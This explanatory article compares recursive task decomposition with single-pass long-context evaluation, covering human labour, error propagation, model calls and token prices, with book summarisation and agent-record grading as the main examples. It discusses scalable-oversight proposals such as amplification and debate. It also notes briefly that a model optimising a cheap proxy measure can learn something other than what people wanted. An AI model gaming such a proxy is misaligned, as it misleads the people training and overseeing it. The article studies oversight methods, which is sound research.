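# The cost of recursive decomposition compared with a single long-context pass in evaluation

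## Two ways to evaluate something too long to check

Recursive decomposition and single-pass evaluation are two ways to judge work that is too long for a person to check directly, such as a book, a codebase or the record of an AI agent (a language model that uses tools over many steps). Recursive decomposition splits the job into subtasks, and keeps splitting those until each is small enough to do or check directly. The answers to the smaller tasks are then used to answer the larger ones. In single-pass evaluation, one model call receives the whole input and returns the judgement. AI safety researchers proposed forms of recursive decomposition in 2018, when language models could not take in a book at once. Some models now can, which raises the question of whether decomposition is still worthwhile.

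The need for either design comes from training, where a model learns a new task from a training signal, a measure of which outputs are better. In a video game, the score provides that signal. For most useful work, a person has to provide it by demonstrating the task or comparing outputs. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) covers a task where this is very slow. Its training books averaged more than 100,000 words, and judging a summary directly means reading the book first, which takes many hours (OpenAI, *Summarizing books with human feedback*, 2021). Faster measures exist, such as counting how many words in the summary relate to the topic, but a model that optimises one can learn to produce something other than what people wanted.

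Agent records can be far longer. Their length is measured in tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, each about three quarters of an English word. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examined one run in which an agent tried to write a machine-learning paper. The run generated almost 13 million tokens, about a hundred books' worth of text, and 89% of those tokens came from helper agents that the main agent had launched. Shorter records can be slow to label too. For *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026), people labeled every step of agents operating a desktop computer. The average record had only 55 steps, yet annotators spent 5 to 20 hours on each.

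Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, a term with two senses. The older one, from 2016, is training a model well with a limited amount of human oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. Splitting the material helps more clearly with the first problem, limited time, than with the second, limited ability, because a chapter that nobody on staff understands is no easier to understand on its own. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives both definitions and notes that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production.

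### One example, both ways

Suppose a regulator has a report of 12 chapters, each 5,000 words long, and wants to know whether a model's 600-word summary of it is accurate. The report is about 80,000 tokens long, and the summary is about 800.

In a single pass, one call receives all 80,800 tokens and returns a verdict, perhaps with reasons. Everything has to fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can process in one call. Wu and colleagues' models had a window of 2,048 tokens, and even one chapter of this report is about three times that long. Five years later, Wang and colleagues put whole agent records, averaging about 145,000 tokens with their screenshots, into single requests. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted them. Claude, Gemini and open models returned errors about payload size, the number of images or the context window. The 13-million-token run is about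 ninety times as long as the average record.

In a recursive decomposition, twelve calls might each receive one chapter and the summary, then write a short note on which of the summary's statements the chapter supports, contradicts or does not address. Three more calls each merge the notes on four chapters. A last call reads the three merged notes and returns the verdict, for a total of 16 calls. The chapter calls are leaves, which are subtasks that are not split further. The last call answers the root, which is the whole task. A task's height is its number of levels above the leaves, so the leaves have height 0 and the root here has height 2.

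Suppose chapter 3 gives 40 accidents, chapter 11 corrects the figure to 55, and the summary gives 40. The single call has both passages in its input and may catch the correction, or may miss it among 80,000 tokens. In the tree, the leaf for chapter 3 reports support and the leaf for chapter 11 reports a contradiction. The calls above them must resolve the conflict from notes, without either passage in their input. If the note on chapter 11 omits the correction, no later call can recover it. This is called error propagation, where a mistake in a lower subtask carries into the answers built on it.

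Carrying context over is a partial remedy. Each call also gets summaries of the earlier parts, so it can relate its own part to what came before, but the call on chapter 5 then has to wait for the call on chapter 4. Wu and colleagues did this for books. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes a similar scheme for agent records. The scheme cuts the record into consecutive batches at points that are safe to split, keeps a sliding memory from batch to batch, and merges the local findings at the end.

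Recursive decomposition also requires choosing where to split the task. Wu and colleagues used a fixed rule to split text into chunks. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) lets the model choose, using one tool that opens a fresh context for a subtask and another that returns only the answer. The paper proves that any computable problem has a recursive decomposition of this kind, and that the context it requires can shrink exponentially. This is a strong result for problems with a definite procedure, but it is much less clear whether judging the fairness of a novel's summary is such a problem. Wu and colleagues left open how far natural tasks can be split at all.

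### Splitting the input and splitting the question

The tree above uses input splitting, in which each call reads a different part of the material. The regulator could instead use criterion splitting, in which each call answers a different question about the same material. For example, if the summary makes 12 factual statements, 12 calls could each receive the whole report and check one statement.

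Criterion splitting can also form a tree. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could replicate published machine-learning papers, and graded each attempt against a branching list of requirements. Each leaf is one pass-or-fail requirement, and each parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores. The researchers kept splitting requirements until they estimated that an expert who knew the paper could check each leaf in under 15 minutes, which produced 8,316 leaves for 20 papers. An automated judge graded each leaf separately, but narrowing the question did not shorten the code the judge had to search. The submitted code was often too long for the context window, so the judge first ranked the files by relevance and kept the top ten.

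The costs of the two kinds of splitting grow differently. Say the material has N tokens and every call also needs s tokens of shared text, such as instructions. Cutting the input into k pieces means the leaf calls read N + ks tokens between them. Asking m questions separately means the calls read m(N + s). The first grows slowly with the number of calls and the second in direct proportion to it. For the regulator's report, if every note runs to 300 tokens and simple arithmetic combines the 12 separate verdicts, the figures are:

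| Design | Calls | Tokens read | Longest chain of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 1 | about 81,000 | 1 |
| Input splitting, by chapter | 16 | about 97,000 | 3 |
| Criterion splitting, by statement | 12 | about 961,000 | 1 |

Criterion splitting uses fewer calls here than input splitting but processes ten times as much text. Some of the re-reading is avoidable, because a system can process the material once and reuse the result for every question. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, did this in their experiments and sped up training by an order of magnitude. The price also depends on the calls' output. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, note that grading one criterion per call multiplies the requests by the number of criteria but raises cost by a much smaller factor. However,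 many of their texts were short, such as dialogue turns and chat replies, and a book would require much more re-reading.

Combining the two kinds of splitting multiplies the number of calls. Wang and colleagues first used a separate call for each pairing of a step in an agent's record with a subgoal of its task, asking whether the step aimed at the subgoal. Records averaged 55 steps and 9 subgoals, so this meant about 500 calls per record before any follow-up question, though all the calls could run at once. They then tried one call per step, carrying over the earlier labels, which required fewer calls but meant the calls had to run in order. Because each call mostly reused the results of earlier calls, they ended up using one request for the whole record.

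### Why anyone would trust the root

The tree design draws on two proposals from 2018. In iterated amplification, proposed by Christiano and colleagues, a person answers a hard question by putting subquestions to several copies of a model and combining the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer by itself, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. To compare two designs for a transit system, one copy might estimate costs while another looks at who would be badly served. For a document too long to read, the person would look at small parts and ask questions that depend on smaller and smaller pieces. Recursive reward modelling, proposed in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), uses models trained on narrower tasks to help a person judge the next, more general model. To help judge a fantasy novel, these models would summarise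 the plot, check the grammar and assess the flow of the prose. The argument for trusting the result resembles a proof by induction. People can check the smallest steps, and each level depends on the one below, so the answer at the root is sound if errors stay within bounds as they move up the tree.

That last condition is the weak point. Leike and colleagues left it open whether small mistakes grow from level to level or whether training can damp them. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) object that the existing protocols assume a person can judge every subtask clearly and correctly. Some subtasks stay hard however finely they are split. For example, experts may disagree about how much a given experiment tells us about a model's honesty. They grant that splitting still helps as long as each subtask is easier to judge than the whole, but how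 often that holds for alignment research is unknown. They also object that current protocols have no good way to account for shared errors when merging results. If four chapters of the regulator's report all rest on one flawed survey, four supporting notes provide little more evidence than one.

The 2018 plans called from the start for replacing the tree with a model that had learned from it and would answer in one pass. In iterated amplification, the decomposition only produces training data, and the trained model then answers directly, perhaps by quite different means. Christiano and colleagues conceded that solving the pieces of a problem independently can be much less efficient than treating it as a whole. Leike and colleagues made low cost an explicit requirement, so that developers would have no incentive to build unaligned agents instead.

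### What makes an evaluation good

If the tree and the single pass disagree about the regulator's summary, one way to decide which did better is to compare both with a trusted reference judgement. A competent person reads everything and decides, and each automated judge is scored on how closely it matches that decision. Starace and colleagues compared judges with expert graders using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. Their best judge reached 0.83. On a similar measure, out of 100, the best judge that Wang and colleagues tested averaged 82.0 across four kinds of label, against 95.4 for humans.

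The reference has to come from outside the judges. Rao and Callison-Burch found that on graded scales, automated judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On the most confident errors of Jev, a classifier-like judge that returns probabilities and no text, language-model judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. A tree and a single pass may therefore agree only because they share a mistake. Similarly, Pilditch and colleagues treat agreement between judges as evidence about a label's reliability and say that only comparison with a ground truth, usually an expert's validated judgement, shows whether the label is right.

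The other meaning of quality is whether a person can trace and check how the judge reached its verdict. Wu and colleagues list this among the advantages of decomposition, because a reader can trace an isolated fact in a summary down the tree to the original passage. Transect, the analysis tool that gives Pilditch and colleagues' paper its title, links each label to the turn of the agent's record that it came from. A single call can cite passages too, but a tree makes omissions easier to trace. With the missing correction in chapter 11, a suspicious reader can open that chapter's note and see that the figure is absent, whereas a single call may leave no intermediate note.

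An evaluation can do well on agreement and poorly on traceability, or the reverse, but only agreement yields a score. Agreement can be measured only on work that someone was able to judge in full. For their experiments, Bowman and colleagues therefore chose tasks that human specialists can do but that unaided non-specialists and current models cannot. When no specialist can judge the work, there is no reference to agree with, and a traceable verdict may be the most anyone can ask for.

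### The four costs

Labour is the number of human hours an evaluation takes, and splitting the evaluation does not automatically reduce it. PaperBench has about 416 leaves per paper. At up to 15 minutes each, they could take an expert as much as 104 hours, and grading by hand did take tens of hours per paper. Splitting saves labour when models grade most of the leaves. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that human oversight of very powerful models will be too costly to apply to every action, and describes handing the work to cheaper AI judges, which will be less accurate. Saving labour this way can therefore increase error, the second cost. Error means wrong verdicts, whether they come from splitting the material, merging the pieces or the length of a single input.

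The third measure is the number of calls and their price. Price need not rise in proportion to the number of calls, as the table shows, because providers charge by the token and usually charge more for tokens a model writes than for those it reads. The last measure is latency, the time until the verdict arrives. It is at least the time needed to run the critical path, the longest chain of calls that must run one after another. For the regulator's report, that chain is one call in a single pass and three in the plain tree. It grows to 14 if every chapter call waits for the one before it.

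## Human labour saved by splitting the task

Splitting a task saves human labour only if people can skip most of the pieces. The main evidence that they can is a book-summarisation experiment that Wu and colleagues ran at OpenAI in 2021. They estimated that collecting a single training label would have taken over 50 times as much human time without splitting the book into a tree of subtasks. However, having people do every subtask in the tree takes about twice as long as having one person read the book and summarise it. The saving came from labelling a few subtasks and relying on the model to generalise to the rest.

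### The 2021 book experiment

The researchers used GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had introduced in 2020, in versions with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A program first cut each book into about 200 passages of about 600 tokens, at chapter breaks or blank lines where possible. The model summarised each of these passages, called leaves, in at most 128 tokens. The program then joined the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group, which gave about 20 summaries at height 1. Higher up, each call covered up to eight summaries from the level below. A typical book needed about 24 subtasks above the leaves, with 20 at height 1, three at height 2 and one at height 3, which produced the final summary.

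Each of these subtasks turns a short text into a shorter one. The researchers first tried separate models for the leaves and for height 1, but found that a single model for all the subtasks worked better.

Each call also received earlier summaries from its own level as context, as many as fit in the 2,048-token window. The researchers tried including earlier passages of the book too, but this worked less well because the window was too short for the model to use them.

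People provided two kinds of label. They first wrote summaries, called demonstrations, which the model learned to imitate. They then compared pairs of summaries written by the model. A separate reward model learned to predict which summary a labeller would prefer, and reinforcement learning trained the first model to produce summaries that the reward model scored highly.

The labelers worked without reading the books. For a leaf subtask they read one passage, and for a higher subtask they read the summaries from the level below. Models wrote those lower summaries because paying people to write them would have cost far too much. The labelers' instructions were to judge each summary only against the text the model had received, even if that text was a set of flawed summaries.

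Training began with the leaves at the start of each book, then moved to the first subtree (the first height-1 task and the 10 to 13 leaves below it), and only later to the full tree. Later subtasks depend on earlier summaries, so labeling those subtasks while the summaries were still poor would have wasted people's time.

### Where the saving comes from

Reading a whole book took a labeler over 12 hours on average, and writing a summary took over an hour more. A leaf demonstration took 6.5 minutes, 2.5 to read the passage and 4 to write the summary. A leaf comparison took only about 1.8 minutes, because a labeler could read the passage once and then compare three pairs. Higher in the tree, a demonstration took 10 to 15 minutes, and so did a set of three comparisons. Summarizing a whole book therefore took more than 52 times as long as even a 15-minute subtask. The researchers estimated that,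 in the time needed for 100,000 labels, labelers could have written at most 2,000 whole-book summaries.

Some of this speed comes from comparing summaries instead of writing them, and comparing does not require a tree. In a test on leaves with the smaller model, 10,000 demonstrations plus 10,000 comparisons gave clearly better results than 20,000 demonstrations, and each comparison took about a third as long as a demonstration.

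The bigger problem with the 50-fold figure is that a label for one leaf covers about half a percent of a book, while a whole-book summary covers all of it. The table below uses the reported timings to compare the work on one average book, allowing 12.5 minutes for each demonstration above the leaves.

| Human work on one book | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Read the book and write one summary | 12 hours + 1 hour | 13 |
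| Write a summary for every subtask in the tree | 200 × 6.5 min + 24 × 12.5 min | 27 |
| Compare one pair of summaries at every leaf | 200 × 4 min | 13 |
| Write a summary for every subtask in the first subtree | 12 × 6.5 min + 12.5 min | 1.5 |

Doing the full tree by hand takes so long because people still have to read everything. At 2.5 minutes each, the 200 passages take over 8 hours to read, and the labelers then write 224 summaries instead of one. Comparisons do not solve this because, with one pair per passage, the leaves alone take as long as reading and summarising the book. Several people could share the work and finish sooner, but the total hours would be the same.

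The saving comes from the last row. Wu and colleagues found that a model trained only on first subtrees, which cover roughly the first 6% of a book, summarised whole books about as well as one trained on the full tree. Results on two automatic tests were broadly consistent with this. On BookSum, a collection of books with existing summaries, the first-subtree model's summaries were slightly closer to the existing ones in wording than the full-tree model's, but slightly further from them in meaning. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts, a separate model gave slightly better answers when it worked from the first-subtree model's summaries. Labelling only the first subtree takes 1.5 hours per book instead of 13, about a ninth of the time.

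Wu and colleagues did not train a model on whole-book summaries for comparison, so it is unknown how many hours each approach would need to reach the same quality. They thought such training was probably infeasible with simple methods, because the model would have had to work out which parts of a very long text each summary drew on.

Their task also made generalising easier, because every subtask was to summarise a short text, so practice on one passage helped with the next. The parts of a codebase may have less in common. Learning to check a payment form, for example, probably helps less with checking encryption code, and if so, people would have to label more of the tree.

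The advantage over whole-book reading is smaller still for evaluation than for training, because someone who has read a book once can judge many summaries of it. In the experiment's final test, the models produced at least 18 summaries of each book for its readers to rate, so twelve hours of reading works out at 40 minutes or less per rating. A single leaf comparison takes 4 minutes including reading, which makes it about ten times quicker rather than 50. Spreading the reading time over several summaries worked less well for training data, because labelers found it hard to write several distinct summaries of the same book.

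### Checking the result still took whole-book readers

Wu and colleagues could train the model with labels on passages and partial summaries, but these labels could not show whether its final summaries were good. To test the final summaries, they chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the review site Goodreads. They needed new books because GPT-3 already knew many older ones. When they changed characters' names in a Harry Potter book, the model still rendered "you-know-who" as Voldemort.

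Two labelers read each book and wrote their own summaries. They then rated the models' summaries, and each other's, from 1 to 7. At 12 hours per reading, the reading took about 960 hours, and the writing took about 80 more. In the same time, labelers could have made about 35,000 leaf comparisons. Evaluating the summaries this way required people to read whole books, no matter how little whole-book reading the training had needed.

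Over 5% of the best 175-billion-parameter model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and over 15% scored 5. Human summaries sometimes received those scores too, but were much better on average. Whole-book summaries also scored well below the summaries for any individual subtask. The researchers expected this, because errors from every level accumulate in the final summary.

One error shows why good scores on the subtasks are not enough. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks a character for her hand. The wider chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model had only the passage, and its summary said "her hand in marriage". A labeler who saved time by reading only that passage could easily have accepted the mistake.

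Wu and colleagues considered letting labelers consult the original text when the summaries they worked from were confusing or contradictory. They decided against it because the models' context windows were too short, the software would have been more complicated, and the labelers' task would have been harder. Checking the original would also have used some of the time saved by splitting the task. It might not have helped in the *Pride and Prejudice* case, since nothing in the mistaken summary looks confusing.

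Labelers complained most often and most seriously that the model mixed up characters and credited actions to the wrong person. It also missed the point of some books. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. The model gave too much space to early material, handled flashbacks badly, and often listed events instead of giving a coherent account. The researchers also noted that better leaf summaries might still miss a novel's central theme, such as a growing love or resentment, if each sign of it is too minor to include in a chapter summary.

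Training on the full tree did not reduce these whole-book problems, though labels from higher in the tree might have been expected to help. The last 175-billion-parameter model trained this way was noticeably worse than the one before it. This may be because the higher labels were less reliable, since labelers agreed less often when working from less coherent summaries. The researchers had also done little tuning of the largest models and could not rule out a bug. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that labels on early passages are useful, but almost no evidence that labor spent near the root is useful.

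### From paid readers to model judges

By 2023, models could summarise a book recursively from written instructions alone, without training labels, but people still had to judge the results. Chang, Lo and colleagues (2023), in *BOOOOKSCORE*, reduced that work by assessing only whether the summary was coherent. Their annotators read only the summary and marked anything that confused them. For example, if a summary introduced a mysterious man without explanation, an annotator could mark the phrase and ask who he was.

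Annotators marked errors in the summaries without reading the books, which took about 30 minutes and cost $15 per summary. They marked 1,193 errors in two GPT-4 summaries of each of 100 new books, which took 100 hours and cost $3,000 in total. Reading the books, which averaged 190,000 tokens, would have taken far longer. However, the annotators could not tell whether a summary was true, so a clear summary of events that never happened would do well.

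The researchers then used GPT-4 in place of the annotators. Its instructions defined eight types of error, such as missing causes, sudden jumps in time and repeated information, and included worked examples. GPT-4 checked one sentence per call, with the full summary for context. The final score, also called BOOOOKSCORE, is the percentage of sentences in which it found no error. The researchers had tried checking the whole summary in one call, but GPT-4 then raised too many trivial questions, and its judgments matched those of people poorly.

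To test the new judge, annotators decided whether the errors that GPT-4 or other annotators had marked were real sources of confusion. They accepted 78.2% of the errors that GPT-4 had marked and 79.7% of those that people had marked. The overall scores were also close. One set of summaries scored 90.8 with GPT-4 as the judge and 89.4 with people, and the other scored 82.4 and 82.1. The researchers did not measure how many errors each judge missed, so a judge that marks only obvious problems could do well on this test.

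Chang and colleagues estimated that using GPT-4 to test further models and settings saved 500 hours and $15,000 of human evaluation. The study's model calls cost $10,000 in total, so the saving in money was less impressive than the saving in time.

With the cheaper judge, they could compare two ways of summarising a book in pieces. Hierarchical merging is a version of Wu and colleagues' tree. In incremental updating, the model reads the book in order and revises one running summary after each piece. Merging usually produced more coherent summaries. With pieces of 2,048 tokens, GPT-4 scored 89.1 with merging and 82.5 with updating, and Claude 2 scored 91.1 and 78.6. When Claude 2 received pieces of 88,000 tokens, the gap disappeared, with scores of 90.3 for merging and 90.9 for updating. Repeated revision seems to make the updated summary less coherent, and larger pieces require fewer revisions.

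Annotators who compared pairs of GPT-4 summaries preferred merging overall, but only by 54% to 44%, and they preferred updating for its level of detail by 83% to 11%. A coherence score therefore replaces human readers only for judging coherence, and a team that cares more about detail could reasonably choose updating despite its lower score.

### Checking facts against the book

The accuracy of a summary is harder to check cheaply, because the checker has to know the book. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) considered it infeasible to pay people to read whole books just to check summaries, so they hired 14 people who had already read recent novels for pleasure. GPT-4 broke five summaries of each book into separate claims, and an annotator checked every claim and quoted evidence from the text where possible.

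Splitting the summaries into claims made the verdicts more precise, but checking the claims was still slow. It took about 11 hours and cost $200 per book, even though the checkers had already read the books. For 26 books and 3,158 claims, the total was $5,200, or about $1.65 and 5 minutes per claim. The checking took almost as long as Wu and colleagues' labelers took to read a book, so someone who had not read the book would need roughly 23 hours for both.

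Kim and colleagues also tested whether models could do the checking. Their best judge was Claude 3 Opus, which received an entire book and one claim in each call. The test was small, with 69 unfaithful claims from seven books. The model's F1 on unfaithful claims was only 58.2 out of 100, which they considered too unreliable to replace people.

### Human and model labour in 2025 and 2026

For short texts, model labels are now much cheaper than human ones. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) estimates that a sample of preference data, which records the better of two responses, costs $1.30 to $1.55 when humans label it and 1 to 2 cents when models both write and label it. The human estimate uses costs from a 2022 dataset and covers only annotators' pay.

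Cheaper labels can be as good as more expensive ones. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) compared a GPT-4o judge with human annotators on 522 customer-support cases. GPT-4o was about 15 times faster and agreed more closely with an expert's labels than the annotators did on almost every measure. However, the task involved only yes-or-no questions about short conversations, such as whether a summary covered the customer's problem.

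Models are also much cheaper than people for some book-length work. *CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) studies how to produce true and false claims about novels for training and testing models. An earlier project paid people who had read the book about $1.70 per claim. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about 7 cents per claim when it received the whole book. When it worked instead from chapter outlines and a book summary that models had already written, the full process cost about 5 cents per claim. On six books that the checker knew well, 83.3% of the claims from outlines were free of errors, compared with 26.9% of those from the full text.

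Here the split process was cheaper and better than the single call, but its claims could not fully replace human ones. After training on them, a small Llama model reached 76.0% accuracy on new claims of the same kind but only 32.2% on claims written by people. Pham and colleagues suggest that human readers ask about details that the outlines leave out. If so, an evaluation built from outlines would miss the same details, and a developer who looked only at the first score would be too optimistic about the model.

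Another way to avoid paying readers is to use opinions they have already shared. *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (Yang and Jin, 2025) calls human annotation impractical for large numbers of stories over 100,000 tokens and uses Goodreads ratings for 600 recent novels instead. When GPT-4o scored chapters separately and averaged the scores, its rank correlation with readers' ratings was about 0.15, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. A smaller model that Yang and Jin trained on reader reviews reached about 0.28. Both correlations are too low for either model to replace readers, but ratings partly reflect taste, so a model could understand a novel well and still predict its rating poorly.

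Even when a model does most of the judging, people have to check its judgements. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of AI agents that write research reports, used Gemini 2.5 Pro for 2,304 report evaluations at an average of 27 cents each. Ten annotators with PhD-level expertise checked a sample of 12 reports. Two people independently labeled each of the sample's 3,695 report-criterion pairs, which took at least 7,390 human judgements, plus a third opinion wherever the two differed. The saving in labour is large only if the model judges the unchecked reports about as well as the checked ones.

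*LongNovel* (2026) shows how people can use splitting to prepare a reference summary for a whole book. To produce accurate summaries of long stretches of 29 Chinese novels, 16 annotators worked on chapters or passages of 2,000 to 6,000 tokens. One person drafted each summary and two others revised it. A model then condensed the human summaries into a single summary of up to 1,500 words. Other models produced faulty versions, partly by inserting errors on purpose, so people did not have to find every error from scratch.

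Two annotators checked 204 of the test summaries against the novels, and their agreement was 0.902. The best model judge, DeepSeek-v4-flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.83 on texts of about 100,000 tokens. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty summaries caught and the share of sound ones accepted, so guessing would give 0.5. The test at that length had only 100 summaries, and the plausible range for the score is 0.75 to 0.90. The human and model figures measure different things. The annotators also had an easier task, because they saw a sound and a faulty summary side by side, while the model judged one at a time.

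## Model calls, tokens and price

When models do the judging, evaluation requires model calls instead of hours of reading. A tree always needs more calls than a single pass, but the price doesn't rise in proportion to the number of calls. At 2026 prices, a 224-call tree like the one from 2021 would cost almost five times as much as a single pass for one average book, while a tree of 13 larger calls would cost only about 30% more.

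### Counting the calls

Suppose every task splits into b subtasks and the splitting goes d levels deep. The top level has one task, the next has b, the next has b², and so on down to b^d leaves. With one call per task, the total is:

1 + b + b² + … + b^d = (b^(d+1) − 1) / (b − 1)

If b and d are both 5, the tree needs 3,906 calls, 3,125 of them at the leaves. One more level would raise the total to 19,531.

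This growth mainly affects trees that split questions, because each answer can raise further questions. When a tree splits the input instead, the length of the material determines the number of leaves. If there are k leaves and each higher call merges b results, the levels above the leaves need about (k − 1)/(b − 1) more calls. For the 2021 book tree, with 200 leaves in groups of about ten, the formula gives 22 calls above the leaves, and the actual number was 24. A book twice as long needs about twice as many calls.

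Iterated amplification, proposed by Christiano and colleagues in 2018, avoids running the full tree by expanding one level at a time. Each training example takes about b + 1 calls, one for each subquestion and one to combine the answers, or 6 when b is 5. Each round of distillation then trains the model to give the combined answer in one call, which adds a level. After five rounds, one call would replace all 3,906, provided that little goes wrong in training. Five rounds of 10,000 examples would take 300,000 calls, as many as 77 full trees, plus the cost of training. This makes sense for running thousands of similar evaluations, but not for checking one unusual codebase.

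Debate, proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018), follows a single path down the tree. One model gives an answer with its reasons, a second model disputes one of those reasons, and they argue about that reason alone until they reach a point small enough for a judge to check. With two calls per level and one for the judge, the five-level example takes 11 calls, however many branches each level has. In an idealised mathematical setting, a judge who can check only simple steps could use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though possibly over an enormous amount of time. The paper gave much less practical evidence, from a basic experiment on images of handwritten digits.

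The low count leaves out work done inside the calls. To defend an answer, an honest debater has to know which reasons will hold up, and may have to work through much of the tree first to find out. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, note that the original proposal assumed an honest debater could carry out an exponential number of steps. They designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number (one that grows like a fixed power of the problem's size), even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. The judge does little work either way, but the total computation depends on how much the debaters do before each turn.

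### The price of one book

The 2021 tree is a useful test case because Wu and colleagues reported its dimensions in detail. Its 200 leaves covered about 120,000 tokens of book text. The limit on summaries rose from 128 tokens at the leaves to 192 at height 1 and 384 above that. When earlier summaries filled the rest of the window, a leaf call could have 1,920 input tokens, more than two-thirds of them from those summaries.

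The table shows what this design and three alternatives would cost at the March 2026 price of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* gives that price as $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. The costs are calculated by assuming that every summary reaches its maximum length, which Wu and colleagues' summaries did not often do.

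| Design | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 tree | 224 | 428,000 | 31,000 | $2.91 |
| 2021 tree without carried-over context | 224 | 151,000 | 31,000 | $1.53 |
| 12 chunks of 10,000 tokens, merged once | 13 | 126,000 | 6,400 | $0.79 |
| Single pass | 1 | 120,000 | 400 | $0.61 |

The 2021 tree costs $2.30 more than the single pass. Carried-over context accounts for $1.39 of that, and small chunks for another 74 cents. Splitting the book into 12 large chunks, each with a 500-token summary, accounts for only 18 cents. Most of the extra cost therefore comes from the short context windows of 2021, which forced Wu and colleagues to use small chunks.

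Chunk size matters because of how much the calls write. Suppose each call's output is a fraction c of the length of its input, and there is no carried-over context. The leaves read the whole text of N tokens, the next level reads cN, the level above that reads c²N, and so on, for a total of about N/(1 − c). The calls write c times as much as they read. If a written token costs five times as much as a token read, the ratio of the tree's price to the price of a single pass is about:

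(1 + 5c) / (1 − c)

If each summary is a fifth as long as its input, recursive decomposition costs 2.5 times as much as the single pass. The ratio falls to about 1.7 when summaries are a tenth as long as their input, and to about 1.3 when they are a twentieth as long. The formula does not include the number of calls.

The number of calls matters more when every call must include the same text. To judge an existing 384-token summary of the book, for example, each call must include the summary along with its own material. This adds about 86,000 tokens and 43 cents to the 224-call tree without carried-over context, but only about 5,000 tokens and 2.5 cents to the 13-call tree. Repeating a long set of grading instructions in every call would widen the difference.

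### Prices in late 2026

By December 2026 the most capable public models cost more than Opus 4.6 had in March. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, and OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, gives the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra. Prices for the next tier of models had fallen slightly. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. Google Cloud charges the same for Gemini 4 Argon, now that a half-price promotion has ended on November 30.

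Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens on all four models, as they did on Opus 4.6. The price of processing the book therefore varies by model, but the price ratios between the designs stay the same. The 2021 tree would cost $4.66 with Fable 5.2 and $2.33 with Opus 5.5, while the single pass would cost 98 cents and 49 cents. A general fall in prices would make a tree cheaper, but not relative to a single pass.

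Unlike a single pass, a tree can use different models for different calls. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* suggests larger models for complex subtasks and smaller ones for routine work. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 costs $1 and $5 per million input and output tokens. If it summarised the 12 large chunks and Fable 5.2 merged the results, the book would cost about 21 cents, less than a quarter of the price of a single pass with Fable 5.2. But a single pass with Haiku 4.5 would cost only 12 cents, so the mixed tree is worth paying for only if Fable 5.2 can improve the verdict by working from Haiku's summaries, without seeing the book.

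Reasoning tokens can change these comparisons much more. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and users pay for this text even though they often do not see it. Google Cloud, for example, charges for reasoning as output, according to its price list. The amount of reasoning varies with the model and the task, so the table assumes 1,000 reasoning tokens per call, at the price of Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

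| Design | Without reasoning | With 1,000 reasoning tokens per call |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 tree | $4.66 | $13.62 |
| 2021 tree without carried-over context | $2.44 | $11.40 |
| 12 chunks, merged once | $1.26 | $1.78 |
| Single pass | $0.98 | $1.02 |

With reasoning, the number of calls does affect the price, and the 2021 tree becomes more than 13 times as expensive as the single pass. An equal allowance per call favours the single pass, because a model judging a whole book may reason for much longer than one summarising two pages. The single pass stays cheaper than the 13-call tree until it uses about 7,200 more reasoning tokens than the 13 calls combined. If those calls use 1,000 each, the single pass can use about 20,000. A difficult judgement could well take that many, so either design could be cheaper. For the single pass to cost as much as the 224-call tree at 1,000 reasoning tokens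 per call, it would need about 316,000, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's maximum output as 128,000 tokens.

### Why long inputs take more computation

The price of a call may not reflect how much computation it uses. Most language models use a mechanism called attention, which compares each token with the tokens before it, so later tokens need more comparisons.

The arithmetic for one token has two parts. The model uses each of its N parameters in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations regardless of the length of the input. Attention adds the second part. In every layer, the model scores each earlier token for relevance and then adds up information from those tokens according to the scores. For each earlier token, scoring and adding up take about 2 × width operations each, where width is the number of values that represent a token inside the model.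 An average token has half the input before it, so the total per token is about:

2N + 2 × layers × length × width

The largest GPT-3 model had 175 billion parameters, 96 layers and a width of 12,288. In its 2,048-token window, the length term added about 1.4% to the arithmetic. In a same-sized model with a longer window, the length term would equal the rest of the arithmetic at about 148,000 tokens and be almost seven times as large at a million.

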